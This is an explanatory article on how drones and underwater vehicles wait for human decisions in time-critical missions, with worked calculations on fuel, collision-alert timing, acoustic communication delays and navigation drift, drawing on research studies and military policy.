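# When Drones and Underwater Vehicles Must Wait for a Human: Human-Machine Teaming in Time-Critical, High-Risk Missions

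## What happens when a vehicle has to wait for a human?

An uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV) is an aircraft with no pilot on board, flown by a remote pilot, onboard software, or both. An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) does comparable jobs below the surface. Engineers often use the term autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) for a UUV that runs on its own software without a cable. UAVs and UUVs usually work in teams with people. In human-machine teaming, people and partly autonomous machines share the decisions of one mission. The operator is the person who supervises one or more vehicles and answers their requests.

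When a vehicle shares decisions with a human, it sometimes has to request a decision and wait for the answer. Its wait time runs from the moment it needs the decision to the moment it can act on the answer. A parked car can wait for hours without much consequence, but an aircraft burns fuel or battery to stay up, and the person or ship below it may be moving.

### What the vehicles do and what people decide

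*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes DroneResponse, a system in which several UAVs search a river for a drowning person while rescuers follow by boat. Armed forces use UAVs for surveillance and strikes. In Ukraine, drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) lists inspecting offshore installations, surveying the seabed and sampling coastal waters among the uses of UUVs. Navies also use them to hunt for mines, which keeps divers at a distance, and oceanographers send them under ice where ships cannot go.

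In much of this work, a vehicle must be at a given place during a limited period, called time on target, for its task to succeed. For example, it may have to be over the right bend of a river while a swimmer is still afloat, or at the recovery point while the ship is there.

People usually keep the decisions that require judgement or cannot be undone, such as confirming what a sensor has found, changing the mission's goal or releasing a weapon. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes one such division of work in OPS-USERS, an experimental system for controlling several vehicles at once. The automation planned routes, divided tasks among the vehicles and scheduled refuelling. It could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in under a second. The operator chose where to concentrate the search, and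 had to verify that a target was hostile and approve the weapon release. In the experiment, human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50%, but it brought no significant gain on tasks that required precise and rapid calculation.

The United States does not require a human in the loop for autonomous weapons, although officials and commentators often cite such a requirement, according to Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". President Trump has since ordered an update to the directive, according to Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The 2023 directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so if a rescue UAV or a survey UUV has to wait for permission,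 that requirement comes from its designers, its owners or some other regulator.

### Why the operator is not already watching

Most of these teams rely on supervisory control, in which the human sets goals and occasionally steps in while the vehicle steers itself. Flying every vehicle by hand takes too many people. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, notes that US civil rules bar one person from flying more than one small UAV at a time without a waiver. It also cites a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials with communications offline.

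The engineer Thomas Sheridan, whose model of supervisory control is used in much later work, gave the supervisor five roles: planning, teaching (entering instructions), monitoring, intervening and learning. A request from a vehicle moves the operator from monitoring to intervening, often without warning. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described such jobs as combining "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Olson and Wuennenberg, in *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, add that operators in this position tend to become less aware of what the system is doing. The person who receives the request may therefore know almost nothing about the vehicle's current situation.

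### One request, step by step

In the river search, a vision model detects a possible victim in a UAV's camera feed, with a confidence above a preset threshold. In the design that Agrawal and colleagues describe, a UAV with a high autonomy level then starts tracking immediately, while a UAV with a low autonomy level must first get a human to confirm the sighting.

The software first has to detect the problem, and if that takes several passes over the same bend, those passes count towards the wait. It then sends the image and coordinates to the ground station, where the request joins a queue, perhaps behind a low-battery alert from another UAV, before anyone looks at it.

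Next the operator has to notice it, which can be hard. Olson and Wuennenberg report that operators of highly automated aircraft scan particular displays to confirm what they expect to see, and that menus can hide other information.

After noticing the alert, the operator needs situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening now and what will happen next. Agrawal and colleagues divide it into the standard three levels: perceiving the surroundings, understanding why they are as they are, and projecting how they will change. In the river example, the operator must see a dark shape in the water, recognize it as a person holding a branch and not as a log, and judge where the current will take that person. Regaining this awareness may take minutes, judging by survey results from merchant ships cited in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), though those minutes include walking to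 the controls.

The decision may then involve more than one person. In the DroneResponse plan, a drone commander confirms the sighting and notifies an incident commander, who confirms it again and directs the boat. If an object partly hides the victim, the human may instead ask for more images from other heights and angles. This request is useful, but the UAV must then collect the images and a human must review them before deciding.

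Finally the command travels back, and the UAV can begin to track. Written as a sum, the wait time *W* is:

$$W = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{return}}$$

The onboard software can measure very little of this. It records only when it sent the request and when a command arrives. If 90 seconds pass without an answer, the operator may be studying the image and about to press a button, or may be dealing with another aircraft and not have seen the alert. The command may also be on its way already. The onboard record is the same in each case. An automatic receipt from the ground station would help a little, since it would prove that the request had arrived, though not that anyone had read it.

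The total must fit within the time the vehicle has. The decision deadline is the last moment at which an answer can still be carried out safely. If a UAV has 20 minutes of battery and needs 8 minutes to fly home and 5 to do the job, its deadline is 7 minutes away, or less if it keeps a safety reserve. Even a good answer in the ninth minute is useless. The wait cost is the loss caused by leaving the decision unmade until a given moment. It may grow unevenly, for example by staying small for six minutes and then jumping.

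### Three arrangements, and what silence does in each

Whether a vehicle waits for a human depends on the role its designers gave that person. Olson and Wuennenberg apply a scale from Charles Billings, an aviation automation researcher, to the case of two aircraft on a collision course.

Under management by consent, the software proposes an action, such as a turn, and does nothing until the operator approves it. The operator therefore needs enough information and time to judge the proposal. Olson and Wuennenberg warn that such informed consent may be hard to give under time pressure.

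Under management by exception, the machine acts unless the human objects in time. The aircraft begins its turn without waiting for approval, and the operator can intervene if the turn seems wrong. This may be more work for the operator, who has to recognise what the aircraft is doing and why, and then find a way to stop it. Sheridan's ten-level scale, which Atyabi and colleagues reproduce, includes a variant in which the computer still waits before acting, but only for a fixed time, during which the operator can veto the action.

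In autonomous operation, the aircraft turns as its designers programmed it to, without human involvement. The operator may have no way to override it.

Academic writers often call the first two arrangements "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches these labels to the Pentagon's categories for weapons.

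| Arrangement | Common label | Nearest Pentagon category | If the operator stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human must approve | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | The vehicle does not act |
| The human may veto | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | The vehicle acts |
| The human is not involved | Out of the loop | Autonomous | Silence makes no difference |

The last column matters most for waiting, and the labels are a poor guide to it. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that placing a human in, on or next to "the loop" does little to explain who controls what. For example, Agrawal and colleagues call their design "humans-on-the-loop", yet their low-autonomy UAV waits for approval before it tracks anyone. According to Just Security, the company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still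 make the final decision on whether to engage. One vehicle can also use different arrangements for different tasks, such as reporting its position automatically but leaving collision avoidance to a person. It is therefore safer to check what happens if nobody answers for each decision separately.

The arrangement can also change during a single wait. A time-out limits how long the vehicle waits before taking a default action. A transfer-of-control strategy is a longer planned sequence that sets who holds a decision, for how long, and what happens if they do not make it. For example, the operator might have two minutes to respond, then a second operator might have one more, and if neither decides, the vehicle returns home.

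### A slow answer and a lost link

A lost link is the loss of the radio, satellite or acoustic connection between vehicle and operator. A slow answer is a different fault, in which the connection works but the reply is late.

Designers have long prepared for lost link by loading a contingency plan, a set of instructions for a foreseen problem. For example, the vehicle may hold for a set time and then return home. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Why can’t large drones just fly with regular air traffic?* explains that a large UAV that loses its command link can follow a programmed course while air traffic controllers allow for its next moves.

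Between a dead link and a healthy one lies a link that is up but too slow. *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026), a measurement study of cellular, aerial-mesh and satellite connections, separates the two properties. A system has connectivity continuity over a period from 0 to *T* if at every moment *t* at least one path *k*, out of the set of paths *P*, is available:

$$\forall t \in [0,T],\ \exists k \in P \ \text{such that}\ a_k(t) = 1$$

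Here *a<sub>k</sub>(t)* equals 1 when path *k* is available. Service continuity requires the age of each packet, measured from its creation on the UAV to its delivery at the other end, to stay within a strict bound. A system can remain connected and still exceed that bound. Neither definition includes the operator, and a link that delivers every packet within milliseconds does not get a request answered quickly if it is fourth in the operator's queue.

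A vehicle may be unable to tell a lost link from a slow human, because in both cases the expected command has not arrived. Some vehicles can narrow down the cause by checking for routine traffic from the ground station. If that traffic continues, the link is probably working and the delay probably lies with the people. If it stops, either the request or the reply may have been lost. This check is often unavailable under water. Atyabi and colleagues describe underwater communication as so slow and low in bandwidth that a UUV has very little chance to exchange data with its operator during a mission. Because silence is normal there, the software can infer almost nothing from it.

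A delayed answer and a lost link call for different responses. If the operator is still thinking, the UAV should probably hold its position and keep the camera on the target, but holding position is the worst choice if a building is blocking the signal. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) gives the example of a drone that flies behind a tall building, loses its link, hovers unintentionally until its battery drains, and crashes. Climbing a few metres might have restored the connection. Conversely, a contingency plan that starts only when the link fails will not start if the link is working but the operator is busy, so the vehicle may keep waiting with no plan for the delay.

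### The dilemma

While a vehicle waits for a human, it can miss its time on target, run out of energy or stay too long where an enemy can hit it. If it gives up waiting and acts, it does so without the human judgement someone thought it needed, and it may make an irreversible error.

The harm from acting without permission, or from waiting for it, depends on the decision. If the river UAV starts tracking a log without permission, it wastes some battery, but if it waits and the current carries a real person out of view, the search may have to begin again, which favours acting early. The decision is harder in a man-overboard search. Agrawal and colleagues' discussions with the US Navy led to a design for UAVs that can float. If such a UAV finds someone and no other help is nearby, it switches off its automatic return on low battery, lands in the water and serves as a beacon. A human may want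 to reverse that decision for many reasons, but the battery limits how long they have to do so.

The case for waiting is stronger with weapons. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. A human approved the attack on the formation, but it is unclear whether that approval covers a search for single tanks nearby. Asking again takes time in which the tanks can escape or the swarm's batteries can run down. Going ahead without asking could kill people whom no human selected as a target.

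## Why is it dangerous for a UAV to wait?

A fixed-wing aircraft stays up only while air flows over its wings, so it cannot stop. While it waits for an answer, it flies in circles, which pilots call holding. Each circle burns fuel it needs for the rest of the trip. Holding is fairly safe in empty sky with full tanks, but it endangers the aircraft or the mission when fuel is low, the target is about to leave, or something nearby can hit the aircraft.

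### What a waiting UAV loses

Fuel is the easiest limit to calculate, because the onboard software can measure how much is left and how fast the engine burns it. Time on target is a separate limit, because a ship can leave or a swimmer can go under while the UAV still has plenty of fuel. The UAV can then arrive too late to complete its mission.

The operator's information also gets older. Suppose a camera spots a lorry that can drive at speed *v* in any direction. After a time *t* the lorry may be anywhere in a circle with the area

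$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

At 40 km/h, the circle covers about 35 square kilometres after 5 minutes and 140 after 10, so doubling the wait quadruples the area to search. Roads make the real area smaller, and the search for a person drifting down a river extends mostly along one line. The area that could contain a mobile threat, such as a missile launcher on a truck, grows in the same way. An operator may approve a detour promptly and still send the UAV towards the launcher, because the detour avoids the launcher's position at the time the UAV requested approval.

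Finally, each minute within reach of a threat adds risk. If the chance of loss is *p* in every minute, and one minute does not affect the next, the chance of surviving *t* minutes is

$$S(t) = (1-p)^t$$

Treating *p* as constant is a simplification that probably understates the danger, since an aircraft that keeps circling in the same place gives an enemy time to notice it and aim.

### A worked example

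A UAV on its way to a target detects an air-defence radar unknown to its planners. It starts to hold and asks the operator whether to take a detour. The target is 12 minutes away by the detour, and the UAV must reach it within 30 minutes. The UAV has fuel for 60 minutes, needs 30 to return from the target, and keeps 10 in reserve. Flying straight home from the holding point would take 25 minutes. For simplicity, this example assumes that the job at the target takes no time.

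| What limits the wait | Calculation, in minutes | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the target before the window closes | 30 − 12 | 18 minutes |
| Fuel to reach the target and return | 60 − 12 − 30 − 10 | 8 minutes |
| Fuel to give up and fly home | 60 − 25 − 10 | 25 minutes |

The decision deadline for the detour is the earliest limit that applies to it, here 8 minutes. An operator who watches only the mission clock will think there are 18. If the answer takes 12 minutes, the UAV still reaches the target with 6 minutes to spare, but it lands with 6 minutes of fuel instead of 10. If it takes 18, the UAV reaches the target just in time and lands with no fuel. A commander may be willing to use some of the reserve, but the UAV would have to wait for that human decision too.

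The wait has to fit into those 8 minutes, so a preset plan to hold for 10 minutes and then carry on would take too long.

With a 1 percent chance of loss per minute of holding, the UAV has about a 92 percent chance of surviving 8 minutes. By 25 minutes, the last moment at which it can return with its fuel reserve intact, that chance falls to 78 percent. After minute 8 the UAV can no longer complete the mission within its fuel rules, so waiting longer adds risk for almost no benefit. If a late answer is unlikely to be useful, the UAV should leave at minute 8.

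The threat can also set the deadline. If the UAV's owner accepts at most a 5 percent chance of loss while holding, the longest wait is

$$t = \frac{\ln 0.95}{\ln 0.99} \approx 5.1 \text{ minutes}$$

and fuel no longer matters. The UAV could instead back off to a safer place 2 minutes further from the target. That reduces the risk, but the target is then 14 minutes away and the fuel limit drops from 8 minutes to 6. Safety from the threat costs waiting time, and the best place to hold depends on how long the answer will probably take.

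### Meeting a whale on time

Civilian UAVs can also have little time to reach a target. Sperm whales, for example, spend only about ten minutes of each hour at the surface. *Real-time Remote Tracking and Autonomous Planning for Whale Rendezvous using Robots* (Bhattacharya, Jadhav and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to get a small UAV to a whale in that time and reports testing it off Dominica.

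A catamaran towed a line of four underwater microphones. Software used the whales' clicks to calculate the direction of each group and passed on new estimates every 10 seconds. The microphones gave no distance, and sounds from the left and right looked the same, so the crew turned the boat about every ten minutes to find out which side the whales were on. The software kept many guesses about each group's position and dropped those that new measurements contradicted. Sperm whales stop clicking at the surface, so silence suggests that the window has opened, but the microphones then no longer provide a direction. A radio tag on the whale can fill this gap, and the team picked up a tag's signal from up to 2 kilometres away.

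The UAV's flight time was part of the calculation. Each guess combined the UAV's position and remaining flight time with a possible position of the whale and a possible schedule of dives. On the boat, the UAV could take off or wait; in the air, it could fly to the whale or go home. For each possible action *u*, the software averaged the time to a meeting over all *M* guesses, and it chose the action with the shortest average:

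$$\bar{T}(u) = \frac{t_1(u) + r_1(u) + \dots + t_M(u) + r_M(u)}{M}$$

Here *t<sub>1</sub>(u)* is the time the action takes if the first guess is right, up to a preset limit, and *r<sub>1</sub>(u)* is an estimate of the time still needed after the action. The terms for the other guesses are defined the same way. The estimate assumes that the UAV takes off only if it can meet the whale at the next surfacing, and follows the whale only while it has enough battery for the round trip. The UAV therefore does most of its waiting on the deck, where it uses no flight time.

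At sea, people still decided when to launch and which group of whales to approach, and the UAV flew there by itself. The team made five attempts and reported the two in which the pilot could fly directly above the whales to measure their true position. In the first, the UAV flew for about eight minutes towards a group that had been silent for one minute, and the estimated position was 187 metres off. If the silence began when the whales surfaced, about nine of their ten minutes at the surface had passed when the UAV arrived. The second flight took three minutes, and the error was 118 metres. Two measured attempts are too few to give a success rate.

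The simulations also tested the automatic launch decisions. A meeting counted as successful if the UAV came within 200 metres of a surfaced whale. Averaged over 40 runs, the success rate was 91.5 percent with 5 minutes of flight time, 96.6 percent with 10 minutes and 98.3 percent with 15 minutes, so the second extra five minutes helped much less than the first. The simulated whales followed paths that the team had filled in between real sightings, and real whales may be harder to predict.

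### When another aircraft is approaching

Near other traffic, the time available shrinks from minutes to seconds. A remote pilot cannot look out of a window, so a large UAV needs detect-and-avoid equipment, which finds nearby aircraft and warns the pilot if one will come too close. The pilot tries to stay "well clear", meaning far enough away that neither aircraft would normally need an emergency manoeuvre.

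The UAV often waits for its pilot while the pilot waits for an air traffic controller to approve the turn. The draft rules described in NASA (2016) allow for both waits with two alerts. A yellow alert comes 55 seconds before the aircraft would lose safe separation, which should leave time to call the controller. A red alert comes at 25 seconds and means the pilot should turn first and call afterwards. The closest approach follows roughly 35 seconds after the loss of separation.

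Santiago and Mueller (2015), in *Pilot Evaluation of a UAS Detect-and-Avoid System's Effectiveness in Remaining Well Clear*, measured how quickly pilots respond to conflict alerts. They ran two simulations with 21 professional UAV pilots. In the first, the median time from alert to command was 16 seconds when the pilot acted without the controller's approval and 27 seconds with it. When the alert came less than 15 seconds before the loss of separation, pilots failed to prevent the loss in 16 of 18 encounters. Santiago and Mueller concluded that pilots should get at least 40 seconds. The response times come only from encounters that ended well, so they probably exclude some of the slowest responses. Pilots were faster in the second simulation, perhaps because of better training and a traffic display built into the main screen.

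In a later NASA simulation with 15 pilots, the main danger was asking for permission. *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance* (Monk, Fern and colleagues, 2018) reports 79 losses of separation for which the pilot was responsible. In 60 of them, the pilot had contacted the controller before turning, although there was no longer time to do so. A red alert with a spoken "Maneuver Now" reduced losses of separation, in large part by showing pilots when to turn without asking first. In urgent encounters, pilots with this alert lost separation 15.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.1 percent for pilots who had only the yellow alert, and their average response time was 8.1 seconds instead of 12.6.

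Smaller UAVs cannot carry the heavy radars that detect distant traffic. *An Examination of Two Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions* (Monk, Rorie and colleagues, 2020) tested a lighter radar, with a range of 3.5 nautical miles (6.5 km), on 12 pilots. The pilots kept safe separation in 99 percent of conflicts, taking about 12.5 seconds to respond to a yellow alert and 8.5 to a red one. But talking to a controller is usually assumed to take at least 15 seconds, and the pilots often had to turn before approval came. They also described their own performance as "as good as it gets", since real shifts are longer and real radio channels busier. Follow-up work by NASA (2020) found that 2.5 nautical miles was the shortest radar range that preserved the red alert in the worst case.

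Some combinations of radar and camera on small aircraft detect traffic reliably only at about 1 nautical mile. A UAV flying at 100 knots and an aircraft approaching head-on at 170 knots close that distance in 13 seconds. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025), on a camera-based system for small UAVs, gives similar times: at most 14.4 seconds for an approaching six-rotor UAV first seen at 287 metres, and 13.1 seconds for a faster aircraft first seen at 525 metres. If a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to respond, the UAV has about one second left to move out of the way.

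The pilot may also be busy with another aircraft. *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, describes a NASA simulation in which pilots took an average of 12.1 seconds to respond when they controlled one UAV and 15.2 seconds when they controlled five. When two UAVs had conflicts at once, the one the pilot was not looking at waited 29.9 seconds, more than half of a 55-second budget.

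Designers have responded by limiting when the aircraft has to wait. *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) summarizes industry standards under which a pilot may turn without approval if the controller takes too long. Responding to a last-resort collision warning needs no approval, and an autopilot may do it as long as the pilot can override it. In an earlier simulation, pilots took 2.8 seconds on average to respond to such warnings, but some took more than 10.

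Automation removes most of that variation. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) reports on helicopter flights in which software had to pass each avoidance command to the flight computer within one second. The test pilots never overrode a command, though they found some unacceptable. They were on board and could see the other aircraft, so the flights give little evidence about how a remote pilot would supervise the same system.

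A compromise is to wait for the pilot only while waiting is safe. In *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021), the onboard system takes over if it predicts a loss of separation within a set number of seconds, or if a delayed command would not arrive in time. Otherwise the aircraft stays on course and under the pilot's control. The United States is still developing certification rules for these arrangements. According to FLYING's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Help FAA Test ACAS X*, the Federal Aviation Administration is using recent flight tests to develop standards for UAVs over 55 pounds (25 kg).

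### Wings or rotors

A multirotor, which lifts itself with several propellers, can stop in the air. It can keep a camera on one spot while the operator looks at the picture, whereas a large fixed-wing UAV at 60 metres per second, banked at 30 degrees, flies a circle about 1.3 kilometres wide. But hovering uses a lot of power. In the ideal case, a multirotor of mass *m* needs

$$P_{\text{hover}} = \sqrt{\frac{(mg)^3}{2\rho A}}$$

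where *g* is gravity, *ρ* the density of the air and *A* the total area that the propellers sweep. A fixed-wing aircraft at speed *v* needs

$$P_{\text{wing}} = \frac{mgv}{L/D}$$

where *L/D* is the ratio of its lift to its drag.

A five-minute wait would use more than a quarter of the battery on a 2 kg multirotor and about 7 percent on a fixed-wing UAV of the same weight. This estimate assumes that each has a 75 watt-hour battery and turns half of the battery's energy into useful work. The multirotor has four propellers 25 centimetres across, draws about 250 watts and can hover for 18 minutes. The fixed-wing UAV has a lift-to-drag ratio of 10, draws about 60 watts at 15 metres per second and can circle for an hour and a quarter.

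These figures don't include time on the ground. If the ground below is safe, the multirotor can land, switch off its motors and wait much longer, although it may lose its view of the target or its radio link. Neither type gains much by stopping when another aircraft is closing in, because the other aircraft keeps moving.

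## Why is waiting a different problem under water?

Water holds a UUV up, so it uses little energy to stay at its depth. A wait that would empty a multirotor's battery may use almost none of a UUV's. But reaching the operator is much harder. A UAV with a good radio link can send a request in a fraction of a second, while a submerged UUV may need minutes to get a short message through, or may have to surface first. The UUV's estimate of its own position also gradually becomes less accurate while it waits.

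### Why UUVs use sound

Seawater absorbs radio waves. Wi-Fi and ordinary radio reach only a few centimetres through it, according to *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (Durrant, Meyers and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a small research UUV from Brigham Young University. Satellite navigation fails for the same reason, so a UUV gets its last GPS position just before it dives. Light can carry a lot of data under water, but only over short distances, and murky water or poor aim interrupts the signal.

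Sound travels much further under water than radio waves do. Its speed in seawater is about 1,500 metres per second, compared with 340 in air, according to *How fast does sound travel?*, a page on DOSITS, an educational website about underwater sound. Radio waves in air travel about 200,000 times faster than sound in seawater.

The further a sound signal has to go, the less data it can carry, because only low frequencies survive a long trip. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024), a survey, gives these figures for acoustic modems, the devices that turn data into sound and back:

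| Frequency | Range | Data rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 kHz | Up to tens or even hundreds of kilometres | Tens to hundreds of bits per second |
| 10–100 kHz | A few kilometres | Kilobits per second |
| 100 kHz–1 MHz | Tens to a few hundred metres | Up to hundreds of kilobits per second or more |

Real modems often do worse. *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) notes that their performance depends strongly on transmit power, hardware and changing water conditions. The Brigham Young UUV can send 30 bytes every 4 seconds, or 60 bits per second. At that rate, a 50-kilobyte picture of a suspicious object would take almost two hours to arrive, compared with 80 seconds at 5 kilobits per second.

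An operator who is unsure about a shape in a river can ask a UAV for more pictures, but with an underwater vehicle, the operator may have to decide from a few numbers or one heavily compressed image. DOSITS's *How is sound used to transmit data underwater?* describes a seabed crawler that signals a ship or a station on shore when it finds an object. People there can then order the crawler to take one photograph, compress it and send it back as sound.

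Contact also comes and goes, because the speed of sound changes with temperature, salinity and depth, which bends the sound's path. This leaves some places in an acoustic shadow that few signals reach. Elsewhere, copies of one signal arrive by several paths, sometimes spread over several seconds (Acoustics Today, 2020).

In *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Cosimo, Costa and colleagues (2026) report how many packets one UUV received from another at sea. In each of four tests off La Spezia in November 2025, one vehicle sent 100 short packets. At 120 metres, 98 arrived, and at 265 metres, 78 did. At about 1 kilometre, only 15 arrived in one test and 9 in another, although the modems used a band that should reach a few kilometres. Depths varied between tests, and reception depended on which way the vehicles pointed, so the results give only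 a rough idea of the effect of distance.

### How long a question takes

If the operator is a distance *d* away and sound travels at speed *c*, a question and its answer spend at least

$$t = \frac{2d}{c}$$

in the water. Over 15 kilometres that is 20 seconds, before anyone has read the question. Only the lowest frequencies in the table reach that far, so even a 30-byte message at 100 bits per second adds 2.4 seconds each way.

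Lost packets can add much more. Suppose each attempt has a probability *q* of arriving, and one loss does not affect the next. To have a 95 percent chance that at least one copy arrives, the vehicle must send the message *n* times, where

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

That is 19 attempts at the 15 percent success rate from the Italian trial, and 32 at the 9 percent rate. The UUV in the trial sent a packet about every 5 seconds, so the question would take between one and a half and three minutes to get through, and the answer would take the same again. Sound travels the kilometre between the two vehicles and back in only 1.3 seconds. In reality, losses probably come in runs, because a vehicle in an acoustic shadow stays there until it or the water moves, so some waits would be much longer.

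In the trial, an operator on the support ship listened to the vehicle's packets and then triggered the next stage by sound. Since the hundredth packet might never arrive, the operator also had a time-out: the procedure allowed them to go ahead once the expected sending time of about eight and a half minutes had safely passed.

### Surfacing to ask

A UUV beyond the reach of its operator's modem can surface to use a satellite link. Climbing from 300 metres at half a metre per second takes 10 minutes, and going back down takes another 10, not counting the time the human needs to respond. If a current of half a metre per second carries the vehicle for those 20 minutes, it ends up 600 metres from where it started and may have to search again for the object its query was about.

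On long missions, UUVs usually surface on a schedule. *An Autonomous Underwater Glider with Improved Onboard Navigation for Unattended Mapping* (Phung, Billings and colleagues, 2025) describes a glider, a UUV that moves forward by making itself alternately heavier and lighter than water. The paper assumes that on ocean crossings the glider surfaces for 5 minutes every 12 to 16 hours to exchange data, get new instructions and determine its position. The British vehicle Autosub Long Range, nicknamed Boaty McBoatface, surfaced about once a day during a five-week voyage of almost 2,000 kilometres in 2022, according to Marine Technology News. Each time, it received new instructions from a team in Southampton.

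A question that comes up at a random moment in the glider's schedule waits 6 to 8 hours on average before anyone can receive it. The operator then has 5 minutes to answer. If the decision takes 6 minutes, the glider has already dived, and the answer has to wait another 12 to 16 hours. The glider could stay at the surface longer, but it would drift and a ship might hit it. A military vehicle also risks detection at the surface, so surfacing to ask for permission may endanger the mission.

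A relay avoids some of this. A buoy or uncrewed boat can pick up the UUV's sound signals and pass them on by radio or satellite while the UUV stays submerged. In the Italian trial, a third vehicle floated at the surface and linked the submerged pair to the ship by Wi-Fi. The UUV must still stay within acoustic range of the relay, and anyone nearby with an underwater microphone may hear its signals.

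### Navigation error and battery use

Without GPS, a UUV estimates its position by dead reckoning, using its last known position, its speed and its heading. Many vehicles combine inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, with a Doppler velocity log, which measures speed by bouncing sound off the seabed. Small errors in these measurements add up over time. The review *AI-Aided Advancements in Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Navigation* (2026) still lists accurate navigation over long periods among the field's central challenges.

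How quickly a UUV gets lost depends on its equipment. *Improving Self-Consistency in Underwater Mapping Through Laser-Based Loop Closure (Extended)* (2023) reports that the best commercial systems drift by as little as 0.01 percent of the distance travelled, or 1 metre in 10 kilometres. Even their error grows without limit until the vehicle gets a new position fix. *Learning-Based System Identification for DVL-Constrained AUV Localization* (2026) reports a drift of about 100 metres per hour, extrapolated from missions of about 15 minutes. Phung and colleagues cite a glider whose dead reckoning was wrong by nearly 50 percent of the distance on a 156-kilometre track, an error that acoustic beacons cut to less than 10 percent.

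This makes a late answer less useful. If a UUV's position estimate drifts by 100 metres per hour and the vehicle waits two hours for permission to inspect an object it has reported, the estimate may be 200 metres off by the time it turns back. Circling may add less error than travelling in a straight line, because some of the errors cancel when the vehicle returns to the same place. Currents are more of a problem in deep water, where the seabed may be out of range of the Doppler log and the vehicle cannot directly measure how fast the water is carrying it. A UUV can avoid most of this error by working among beacons with known positions, since such networks are accurate to about a metre, but they cover only a few kilometres.

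An hour of waiting uses far less of the battery in some vehicles and operating modes than in others. Phung and colleagues estimate that their glider can run for 4,300 hours on a rechargeable battery when it crosses deep water slowly with most equipment off, so an hour of waiting uses about 0.02 percent of the battery. In survey mode, with its propeller and sonar running, the battery lasts 120 hours, and an hour uses about 0.8 percent. The UUVs in the Italian trial last 14 hours at top speed, so an hour uses about 7 percent.

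Listening for an answer takes very little power. *The WHOI Micro-Modem* (2014) describes a modem that needs about 80 milliwatts to detect an incoming signal. A UUV that can switch off its propeller and main sensors can therefore wait a long time and still detect a reply, if it has somewhere safe to stop.

### Where a UUV can stop

The Brigham Young UUV is slightly lighter than water, so it floats up if its power or control fails. It also steers with fins, which work only while water flows past them. If it stops its propeller to wait, it can no longer hold its heading or depth, and it rises. Rising is a sensible default in the Utah lakes where the team tested the vehicle, but in a shipping lane it would put the vehicle in the path of traffic.

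Other UUVs can make themselves heavier by taking in water, and some of these could wait on the seabed. A vehicle resting there uses almost no energy and drifts much less than it would in open water, but the bottom must be fairly flat and firm, and the vehicle must withstand the pressure. The model in the Italian trial can adjust its buoyancy but has a maximum depth of 300 metres, so in the open ocean it would reach its limit long before the bottom. It would have to drift with the water or keep moving.

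Floating up doesn't help a vehicle under ice, because it comes to rest against the ice and still has neither GPS nor a satellite link. Some UUVs have never come back from under ice. In early 2018, Autosub Long Range spent 51 hours under Antarctic ice, including 20 hours beneath a section of ice shelf 550 metres thick. The National Oceanography Centre (2018), which developed it, had no communication with it for 90 percent of its time in the water. After a 48-hour mission, the vehicle circled 900 metres below the ship while it waited for people. The sea surface had frozen, so the ship had to help open a hole before the engineers could guide the vehicle up through it.

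The meeting point may also move. Phung and colleagues recall missions in the Canadian Arctic in 2010 and 2011 in which a UUV had to return to a camp on drifting ice. The camp moved up to 25 kilometres a day, or about a kilometre for each hour of delay. Returning to the launch coordinates would have taken the vehicle to the wrong place, so the camp guided it back with a long-range acoustic signal.

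### What a mine-hunting team must agree in advance

Some decisions can wait even when contact is poor. van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, compare several kinds of military human-machine team. In one scenario, the crew of a naval mine hunter works with a group of UUVs to find and dismantle sea mines. The surroundings are fairly static and predictable, and there is usually little time pressure. Unlike a lorry or a swimmer, a mine on the seabed will probably still be there in an hour.

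The UUVs may, however, run into a problem when they cannot contact the ship. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore argue that the team needs work agreements that allow for unexpected situations. These agreements limit what the machines may do, so that people know what to expect from them when they are out of contact. The crew has plenty of time to prepare the agreements before launch.

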